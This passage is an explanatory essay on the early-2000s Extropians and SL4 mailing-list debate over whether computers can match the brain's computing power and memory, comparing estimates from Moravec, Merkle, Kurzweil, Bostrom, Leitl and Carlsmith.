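# The early-2000s debate on whether machines can match the computational capacity of the human mind

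## The question and the mailing lists that argued it

Around 2000, people who wanted to build machines with general intelligence argued over whether a computer could match or exceed the computational capacity of the human mind. They did much of this on public email lists, which kept archives of the messages. Few of them worked in university AI departments, where general intelligence had fallen out of favor as a goal. They were mostly programmers, scientists, philosophers and well-read amateurs.

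People in these exchanges used "capacity" in different senses. One person would compare how many operations a brain and a computer perform each second. Another would reply that any computer can run any program given enough time, and someone else would ask whether a human could follow the thoughts of a far larger mind. These questions require different evidence, and answering one may not help answer the others.

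### The lists and the people on them

The Extropians list was the oldest. The Extropy Institute ran it. Two graduate students with no money had started the institute to promote "extropy", a word they coined for the opposite of entropy. One of them, the British-born philosopher Max More, dated the list to 1991 or 1992 in *Re: Nextropians* (More, 1999) and said he still had practically all of its messages. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians with no patience for talk of finite resources or the heat death of the universe. This attitude is relevant to their later arguments about physical limits. An institute co-founder, commenting at Roots of Progress, later named the economist Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney, an early contributor to Bitcoin, among the people who came out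 of the movement. A new list, extropy-chat, replaced the original in 2003.

SL4 split off from the Extropians list. Eliezer Yudkowsky started it, and *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to February 6, 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how far a future technology is from what a person finds familiar. A member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that machine intelligence was the biggest of the many wild topics. SL4 was stricter than the Extropians list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, with moderation and a preference for advanced subjects. It was nearly inactive by 2011.

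Ben Goertzel ran the AGI list for people designing actual systems, and people were still posting to it in 2024. In a later note on his lists, he gave 2004 as the year he started it, but he was already arguing there in November 2002.

Six people matter most here. Goertzel, a mathematician by training, had worked on an AI system at a company called Webmind and was now building its successor, Novamente. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which opened in July 2000, and wrote about AI that could improve its own design. He mentioned in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (2000) that he and Goertzel had been trading comments on SL4. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, wrote about brains and the physics of very large computers. Eugen Leitl, a chemist by training, wrote mostly about hardware. Lee Corbin, a frequent contributor to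 the Extropians list, wrote about the philosophical questions, including how far human understanding can reach. James Rogers, a software engineer, came to AI through the mathematics of information and sometimes told the AGI list that he was not free to explain his reasons.

Messages like these are good evidence of who argued what and when, but poor evidence of how common a view was, since prolific writers fill the archives and silent subscribers left no trace. The archives also have gaps. A reader of *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* pointed out that the extropy-chat archive begins about a year and a half after one copy of the older archive stops. The participants did not treat their posts as finished work, either. In the debate that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) held on the Extropians list, Hanson complained that discussion kept breaking up into lists of possibilities,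 so that no single view got enough criticism for anyone to make progress. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose ideas they were debating, ranked several futures by likelihood and, in the same sentence, called betting on them "really foolish now".

### How "AGI" got its name

People on the mailing lists needed a new term for their goal because "artificial intelligence" had come to mean something else. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, recounts how mainstream researchers turned from general-purpose systems to special-purpose ones in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. Many of those who kept the original goal saw "AGI" as the original "AI", with a letter added to distinguish it from special-purpose work.

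Goertzel gives the usual account of the term's origin in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin, a software developer who had also worked at Webmind, were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but the editors disliked that term because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive of programs like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for the view that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

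Messages from the time mostly fit this account. In February, Goertzel (2002) was still recruiting for a "Real AI" in *New Novamente team members sought*. By May 20 he was using the term "AGI" in *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*, a list of questions on which he asked designers for their views. In November, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The nature of academia*, gave the book's title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", a compromise between the two terms.

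Peter Voss, who was starting an AI company in California, also used the phrase "artificial general intelligence". His December 23, 2001 post to the Extropians mailing list, *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops* (Voss, 2001), invited investors and "bright people" to hear about his company's "AGI model". It is unclear whether he and Legg arrived at the phrase separately. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had used it before either of them, though Goertzel learned of this only some years later.

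Gubrud (1997), writing about arms races in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can stand in for a human in essentially any industrial or military operation. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, defined it more loosely as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was built.

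The two definitions differ on hardware. Gubrud's requires a machine to match the brain's speed, so a slower machine would not qualify however well it reasoned. Goertzel and Pennachin's doesn't mention speed or memory, so how much computing an AGI needs is an empirical question.

Goertzel and Pennachin contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs for one kind of task, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. A chess program of the period could beat almost anyone at chess but could not play checkers unless a programmer wrote another program for it. They granted that some narrow programs were extremely successful, but doubted that enough of them would add up to a mind, because the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often a bad way to build it as part of a whole. They also acknowledged that AGI work had a reputation close to that of perpetual-motion research,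 and that none of the approaches in their book had yet been "terribly successful". The serious forecasts they had heard from people who thought AGI was possible ranged from five years to centuries.

"General" did not mean unlimited, either. Goertzel has written that every real system will be better at some problems than others. The word's meaning has since changed, and Wang complains in a 2026 revision of his introduction that many people now take AGI and large language models to be the same thing.

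### Some basic terms

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down its output fiber. When someone touches a hot pan, neurons in the fingertip fire, neurons in the spinal cord fire in response, and the arm pulls back. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron's pulse affects another neuron. Synapses can grow stronger or weaker with experience, and much learning seems to consist of these changes. For example, a rat that hears a tone before each mild shock soon freezes at the tone alone, in part because the synapses that carry the tone to a region involved in fear have strengthened.

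An operation is one elementary step of computing, such as adding two numbers. A fast desktop processor in 2000 performed about a billion operations per second. The equivalent figure for a brain can't be measured directly, because brains have no predefined set of elementary steps. People have to choose how many operations a pulse crossing a synapse should count as, and their choices have varied widely.

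A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. A laptop, unlike a single-purpose thermostat, is universal apart from its finite memory. With the right software, it can play the games of a 1980s console by imitating the console's chips step by step. The Church–Turing thesis, named after the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, holds that a universal computer can work out anything a person could by following definite rules with pencil and paper, as in long division. Some well-defined tasks are beyond any such procedure. For example, Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The thesis is not a theorem, because "following definite rules" is an informal idea. It concerns rule-following, so extending it to everything neurons do requires a further claim.

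Algorithmic information is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A one-line program can print the digits 01 repeated a million times, so that string contains very little algorithmic information. Two million coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, make a string of the same length, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

### Five questions about capacity

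On September 7, 1998, Hal Finney sent the Extropians two messages less than two minutes apart, one about computing power and the other about understanding. The messages show how much two senses of "capacity" can differ.

The message about power dealt with how fast the brain computes and when machines will compute faster. Finney assumed that the world's total computer power would keep growing with the economy and with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Computers would then supply most of the combined power of people and machines within a few decades. If someone could also give computers problem-solving methods as good as people's, and their total power grew to thousands and then billions of times humanity's, Finney thought it plausible that problem-solving ability would grow by a similar factor. This depends on finding those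 methods, which faster chips do not supply. Hanson had already raised a different difficulty. Human progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Even an exact figure for the brain's speed would therefore not show what effect extra speed has on progress.

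How much the brain stores is a separate question from how much it computes, though people often asked about both together. In his list of questions, Goertzel asked each designer how much memory and processing power they thought human-level intelligence would take. Something can store a great deal without computing anything, as a library does.

Another question is whether the brain computes anything that a computer cannot, which no number can settle. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that some step in human thought lies outside what a universal computer can do. If he is right, faster chips and larger memories will never make up the difference. Otherwise, a computer could in principle do whatever the brain does, given enough time and memory.

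Finney's other message that evening, a repost from July, was about what a mind of a given size can understand, and its argument did not depend on operations per second. Finney objected to the popular claim that a superhuman mind would be to humans as humans are to insects, and so beyond all human comprehension. He replied that the comparison was badly put, since insects probably understand nothing at all. But a butterfly has a working model of its surroundings, in which a human is a large animal to avoid, and the model is right as far as it goes. People might likewise predict some of what a superior mind would do without coming close to appreciating its thoughts.

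The last question is what physics permits. Gubrud pointed out that electronic parts already passed signals a million times faster than neurons, and that engineers might eventually pack them more densely too. This suggests that the brain is far from the physical limit. That limit depends on the speed of light, energy, heat, and the amount of matter available to build with, and it applies to brains as much as to machines.

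A pocket calculator shows how much the answers to these questions can differ for a single system. A tireless clerk could use the calculator with endless paper and a rulebook for which numbers to copy, which keys to press and where to write each result. With a suitable rulebook, the clerk, the calculator and the paper form a universal computer. Given unlimited time, they can run any program that a supercomputer can run, including a simulation of a brain, if a computer can simulate a brain at all.

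Suppose, for illustration, that one second of human thought takes a hundred trillion operations and that the clerk performs one per second. The clerk would need more than three million years to work through that second of thought. At thirty results to a sheet, the paper would make a stack about 330,000 kilometers high, most of the way to the Moon. A similar gap separates AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's ideal of an intelligent agent, from any program that a real machine could run. Deep Blue, by contrast, did run on a real machine, and Finney admired it for looking through billions of chess positions, but it only played chess.

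## Estimates of the brain's processing speed and memory

Around 2000, estimates of the brain's speed ranged from about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) to 10²⁰ operations per second, a millionfold difference. People calculated each one by multiplying a few quantities, some well established and some guessed, so a reader can redo the calculation and replace any number that looks wrong. Some people started with a task that computers could already do, and scaled up from the part of the brain that does it to the whole brain. Others started with the number of parts in the brain, or the energy it uses, and decided how much computing to assign to each part or unit of energy.

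### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started his estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because robot vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibers run from the retina to the brain, and each signals whether brightness in a small patch of the image changes across the patch, which suggests an edge, or over time, which suggests motion. The retina processes about ten images a second, and a robot vision program needs around 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion.

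1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The retina's processing is equivalent to 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computation for its size, the total is 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for efficient programs that do the work of a group of about a thousand neurons without imitating the individual cells.

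Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer would. That is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and added in *Power and Presence* (1998) that hardly anyone else could. On that assumption, Kasparov and Deep Blue applied about the same computing power to chess, consistent with their roughly equal play. The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Moravec had assumed 1/3,000, the same match would have implied that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

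The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had already made a similar calculation from the retina in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He assumed 100 additions per fiber, 100 times a second, which gives the retina 10¹⁰ additions per second, ten times Moravec's later figure. But he scaled up to the whole brain by the number of nerve cells, where Moravec used volume. With 10⁸ cells in the retina and between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² in the brain, the brain is only 100 to 10,000 times larger, so its estimated capacity is between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ additions per second. Merkle noted that this agreed well with an earlier estimate of Moravec's. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Merkle's higher figure for the retina partly offsets his smaller ratio of brain to retina.

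### Counting synapses and energy

The more common approach was to count synapses and multiply by how often each one does something. Kurzweil used it in a magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992):

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil treated every connection as working all the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used more synapses and a lower rate, and also allowed for the information in each signal. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, calculated:

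10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

He gave this as 10¹⁷ operations per second, counting a bit as an operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems very redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower figure.

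A program can save computation by removing the redundancy in neural tissue, and Bostrom expected the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to have at least as much redundancy as the retina. He reasoned that the retina was unlikely to be unusually redundant, because detecting edges is a basic task that evolution has probably had every chance to optimize. But removing redundancy requires knowing what each group of neurons does, and Bostrom acknowledged that neuroscientists did not yet know enough about the cortex to simulate it this way.

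The largest of these estimates came from Eugen Leitl, in a mailing-list message from January 1997. In *UPLOAD* (1997), he asked what it would take to run a copy of a human brain on a computer:

10¹¹ neurons × 10,000 synapses × 100 operations × 1,000 steps per second = 10²⁰ operations per second

Leitl's simulation would update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a pulse had arrived. He calculated that a PC of the day, limited by how fast it could fetch numbers from memory, would need 32,000 years to simulate one second of brain activity. His subject line included "advocatus diaboli" (devil's advocate), so he may have meant to make the task look hard.

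Merkle, meanwhile, asked how many operations the brain could afford. In an insulated nerve fiber, a pulse jumps about a millimeter at a time between gaps in the insulation. At each jump, a stretch of the fiber discharges and recharges like a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Merkle estimated its capacitance at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts. The energy stored is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain uses about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for computing:

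10 joules per second ÷ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per jump = 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. A person can recognize an image in about a tenth of a second. In that time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses, at a millisecond each, and it probably travels about 100 millimeters. This suggests one synapse per millimeter, so one jump is worth about one synapse operation. The conversion is shaky because it uses the spacing along a single route through the brain, but nerve fibers branch, and a branch can form many synapses within a millimeter. Merkle also multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 pulses per second to get 10¹⁶ operations per second. After weighing his methods, he settled on a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

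In July 1999, another subscriber, Paul Hughes, objected to Yudkowsky that nobody could know what a human-level AI would require, since nobody had built or even designed one. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed one, and that he had to guess at the hardware before writing the software because the available hardware affects the design. He guessed 10¹⁷ operations per second on ordinary processors, without deriving the figure. It matches Bostrom's upper figure, but it concerns the needs of Yudkowsky's own design, so it adds little to the evidence about brains.

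| Estimate | Method | What the computer has to reproduce | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, retina | Scales up by number of nerve cells | The output of groups of cells | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Moravec | Scales up from the retina by volume | The output of groups of about 1,000 neurons | 10¹⁴ |
| Merkle, energy | Divides the brain's power by the cost of a pulse | Pulses reaching synapses | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
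| Merkle, synapses | Synapses × pulses per second | Pulses reaching synapses | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil | Connections × calculations per second | Every connection | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, upper figure | Synapses × signals per second × bits | Every neuron, in simplified form | 10¹⁷ |
| Yudkowsky | Guess | His own AI design | 10¹⁷ |
| Leitl | Synapses × operations per millisecond | Every synapse, every millisecond | 10²⁰ |

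### Why the estimates differ a millionfold

Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Leitl all assumed 100 billion neurons but disagreed about how much computing to allow for each one. Moravec's figure works out to 1,000 operations per neuron per second, Kurzweil's to 200,000, Bostrom's to about a million and Leitl's to a billion.

These estimates describe the computing resources needed for different tasks. A programmer who knows what part of the brain does can get the same result using whatever method needs the least computation. Without that knowledge, the programmer has to copy the mechanism and hope that it produces the same result, which means simulating every synapse, including those that contribute little. If the chemistry inside the cells also matters, the simulation has to include that too.

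Simulating the brain in finer detail takes far more computation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for simulating a whole brain. They range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second) for a model of populations of neurons, through 10¹⁸ for a network of individually firing neurons and 10²⁵ for the cells' metabolism, to 10⁴³ for the random behavior of single molecules. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants, who included Leitl, Merkle and Hanson, put the necessary level of detail somewhere between firing neurons and metabolism. Carlsmith warns that people who attend such a workshop are hardly a representative sample.

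Carlsmith uses a computer chip to show that estimating computing speed by counting parts can be badly misleading. The V100, a graphics processor often used for AI, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, so that estimate is 200,000 times too high. The brain may not resemble a chip in this respect, and a count that leaves out something essential could also be too low. But a gap of this size between Moravec's figure and Leitl's need not mean that either of them made an arithmetic mistake.

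### Testing the assumptions

The firing rate is the easiest number to check. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at each connection, and Bostrom assumed 100 signals. Neurons can fire that fast, but recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 pulses per second. Energy also limits the rate. Carlsmith cites Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 pulses per second for each neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 pulses per second.

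This correction considerably lowers most of the synapse-based estimates. With Carlsmith's rate, Kurzweil's calculation gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, Merkle's gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and Bostrom's gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. All are within about a factor of 25 of Moravec's figure. Leitl's estimate does not change, because his simulation performs the same computation for a silent synapse as for an active one.

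The number of operations to allow for each pulse is much harder to settle. When a pulse reaches a synapse, the receiving neuron's voltage rises or falls by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. In the simplest model, this takes one addition. But the effect also builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and the timing may influence whether the neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed at least 40 operations for this and another 10 for learning. Carlsmith used a low figure of 1 and a high figure of 100. If a simulation has to update every synapse every millisecond, even one operation per update requires 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for the whole brain.

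Moravec's method avoids these questions but depends on the retina being typical of the brain. Sandberg objected in 1998 that the retina is highly optimized and fairly uniform, which could bias the result. Moravec agreed that it is optimized but argued that, because vision matters so much to survival, the retina may do more computing for its size than average brain tissue, so scaling up from it would if anything overestimate the brain's capacity. Neither had a way to measure this. The retina also probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and it has fewer loops that feed signals back to earlier stages.

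Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate where a moving object is going, adapt to enormous changes in brightness, and respond when an expected flash fails to appear. Carlsmith looked at two artificial neural networks trained to predict the pulses that retinal cells send to the brain. One predicted the responses of salamander cells to natural images almost as well as one recording of the real cells predicts another. It would need about 10⁷ FLOP/s per output cell if it covered many cells at once. The other, for primate cells, would need about 10⁸, compared with the 1,000 calculations per second that Moravec had allowed for each cell.

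Scaling these networks up to the whole brain gives an estimate of between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight because the networks' designers had not tried to find the smallest network that would work, and because predicting exact pulses may be much harder than doing the useful part of the retina's job. He was also surprised that the functions Moravec left out would need ten thousand times as much computation as the ones he included.

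Volume is also a questionable basis for scaling from the retina to the brain. Sandberg thought it misleading to compare volumes of tissue with different structures, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. According to Carlsmith, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, and 4,000 to 100,000 times the volume, and it uses about 4,000 times as much energy. Depending on the measure, Moravec's estimate of 10⁹ for the retina scales to anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. The retina's size is also in doubt, since Moravec put its weight at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4.

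### How much the brain stores

Most people who estimated the brain's memory also counted synapses, because they thought the brain stores what it learns mainly in the strengths of its synapses. Moravec assumed 10¹⁴ synapses with one byte (8 bits) each, which makes 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 million megabytes. He noticed that computers had long come with about one megabyte of memory per MIPS of speed, and that his estimates of the brain's speed and memory fit the same ratio. But he had chosen one byte per synapse more or less arbitrarily, so the fit may be a coincidence. Bostrom also thought one byte per synapse was reasonable, and concluded that speed would be a bigger obstacle than memory.

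Leitl allowed 50 bits per synapse and rounded the total up to 10¹⁷ bits. Storing that much on the best memory chips then in laboratories would have taken 50 tons of chips drawing 100 megawatts. Much of the 50 bits went to recording which neuron each synapse connects to in his simulation, since identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits. The brain doesn't need to store this number because the fiber itself makes the connection, so these bits don't represent anything the brain has learned.

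In the 1986 paper *How Much Do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people hold in long-term memory. He used experiments in which people studied pictures, text and other material and then took memory tests. They seemed to add about two bits per second to their long-term memory. At that rate, someone would take in about 3 × 10⁹ bits over 70 years, at 16 hours a day. Landauer's estimates of how much an adult retains were around 10⁹ bits, a little over 100 megabytes.

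Moravec's figure is about 800,000 times larger than Landauer's. Both could be right, since they measure different things. Landauer estimated how much people can show they have learned, and such tests are a poor measure of skills like riding a bicycle or following a conversation in a noisy room. Moravec estimated how much the synapses could hold. A brain might store the same thing many times over, or use much of its capacity for processing. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs to store them.

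Later measurements support Moravec's guess of about a byte, at least roughly. Carlsmith cites a 2015 study by Thomas Bartol and colleagues that found at least 4.7 bits per synapse, though other work he mentions points to as little as a quarter of a bit. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 4.7 bits each makes about 6 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes. (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a 2026 paper on the computing capacity of civilizations, gives 4.7 as the number of distinguishable states of a synapse. It is the number of bits, which corresponds to about 26 states.)

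Memory can be the tighter constraint in practice, despite Bostrom's expectation. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes (10¹⁶ bytes) of synaptic strengths needed for a brain-sized simulation, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step.

### The fullest review

Carlsmith's report is still the most thorough attempt to put these arguments together. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, mainly neuroscientists, physicists and computer scientists. He tried four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software.

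Carlsmith gave the most weight to modeling the brain's mechanisms. Multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 pulses per second and by 1 to 100 operations per pulse gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes from 100 FLOP/s per neuron, for a very simple model, to a million for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which uses equations for the electrical currents in a nerve cell. For 100 billion neurons, that is also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He guessed that learning would fit within the same range. He also doubted that other forms of signaling, such as slowly spreading chemicals and the brain's non-neuronal cells, would add much, since most of them are slower, less precise or less common.

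Carlsmith's second method applied Moravec's approach to the visual cortex as well as the retina. An efficient program could sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, using 10⁹ operations per image. At ten images a second, that is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guessed what share of the visual cortex does this job and how much larger the program would need to be to match human vision fully. His guesses gave totals between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He put little trust in them, and said he had pulled one of the factors "out of thin air".

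The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, that is also the maximum number of operations the brain can perform per second. The limit depends on this assumption, because a computer can in principle calculate without erasing anything. Several of Carlsmith's experts were still very confident in the limit, because the brain's parts are so far from this kind of efficiency. A single pulse in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

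The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many signals cross the brain's connections each second, then multiplied that number by the ratio of calculation to communication in eight supercomputers. The result was about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A similar comparison with a single V100 chip suggested 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not examined either calculation closely and did not rely on them.

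Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. These were personal judgments, and he pointed out that he was not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures. His estimates are also weak evidence of the minimum, because a better design might need less computation, just as a better engineer might build a 100,000-brick bridge with fewer bricks.

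### How complicated is one neuron?

The strongest objection to the lower estimates is that a single neuron may do far more than add up its inputs. A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, branching fibers that can combine signals in complicated ways before passing them on to the cell body. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to match it accurately. When they removed the currents from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

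Carlsmith calculates that the larger network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps to predict one millisecond of a neuron's activity. Each step counts as two operations, so predicting one second takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations. For 100 billion neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, twenty times Leitl's figure.

Carlsmith found this suggestive but not strong evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network could probably do the same job, and they had aimed to match individual pulses very precisely, which the brain may not require. Predicting a system's behavior also differs from being able to do what the predictor can do. Forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't perform the other computations that a supercomputer can. To get around this problem, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living neuron a task that their network could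 learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. If the neuron succeeded, the low estimates would be much harder to defend.

Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested that dendrites might require less computation because they branch like a tree, which limits how many separate combinations they can compute. A simple model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs makes 1,000 additions and then uses perhaps 10 operations to decide on an output, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 signals and does its own 10-operation step before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree cannot have more of these branch steps than it has inputs, so the total could grow about elevenfold at most.

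Amodei's argument compares models that process every input at every time step, whereas the lower estimates are low in large part because they ignore synapses that receive no pulse. If dendritic branches need updating every millisecond even when no pulse arrives, a few hundred of them could increase the computation needed to simulate a neuron a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith considered dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to determine when neurons fire.

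A working brain emulation would simulate a brain's cells and connections well enough to reproduce its behavior, which would show which details matter. The obvious place to begin is *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons, whose connections biologists mapped by 1986. Yet when Carlsmith was writing in 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle, and researchers still did not know enough about what the individual cells do.

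### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates have not narrowed the range. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) models the brain as a computing system and applies the model to a worm, a fruit fly, an ant, a mouse and a human. For humans it gives a range of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a separate figure of 6.24 × 10¹⁸. These figures are mostly above the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that Carlsmith found plausible. The units also differ, because the 2025 paper counts high-precision arithmetic of the kind scientific supercomputers do, whereas Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for signals at a synapse.

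Other researchers mostly reuse older numbers. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on what counts as an operation, and uses the brain as a rough unit of measurement. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same figure but raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁶ on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient, and allows for a hundredfold error in either direction. Papers like these that agree on roughly 10¹⁵ are largely repeating Carlsmith's 2020 judgment.

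## Whether brain estimates show how much hardware an AI needs

People estimated the brain's speed mostly to predict when AI would arrive. They reasoned that if a brain performs N operations per second, a machine with human-level intelligence needs about N too, and it should arrive around the time someone can afford a computer that fast. The comparison had reached the general news by November 2002. *US to create 'computer brain'*, a report on two supercomputers the US government was buying from IBM, gave their speed as half a quadrillion (5 × 10¹⁴) calculations per second and equated this with the "thinking capacity" of a human brain.

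An estimate of the brain's speed may show that N operations per second are enough, given the right program, since brains manage with N. It can't show that a machine needs that many, because the brain is only one design. A person takes several minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers, while a pocket calculator does it at once with a few thousand transistors. The estimate also doesn't show when anyone will write the program. In 2000, nobody could make a computer of any speed tell cats from dogs as reliably as a three-year-old does.

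Moravec stated that his figure assumed an efficient program, and that copying the brain in finer detail would raise the requirement, "maybe a lot".

### Five reasons to lower the estimates

In June 2002 Mike and Donna Deering, who posted to SL4 from a shared account, gave five reasons why the brain estimates were "seriously inflated". They concluded that a $1,000 desktop computer was at most three doublings away from being able to run software that solves complex problems as well as a person. Leitl answered them point by point the same day. He first argued that estimates by accomplished people had grown over the years, and that nothing he saw in the neuroscience journals suggested they would now shrink. In his view, biology keeps turning out to use what look like side effects of its own machinery.

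The Deerings first argued that many neurons do work that would not help anyone design a molecular machine, such as regulating blood pressure, heart rate and hormones, or controlling balance, walking and the muscles of speech. Leitl replied that the rest of the nervous system handles low-level functions. This is too strong, since the brainstem, which is part of the brain, controls breathing and heart rate. He argued more convincingly that an intelligent machine also has to perceive the world and act on it, or at least represent it internally, so it will use about the same share of its resources for such work. In any case, leaving out the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement and has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, would cut a count of neurons only about fivefold.

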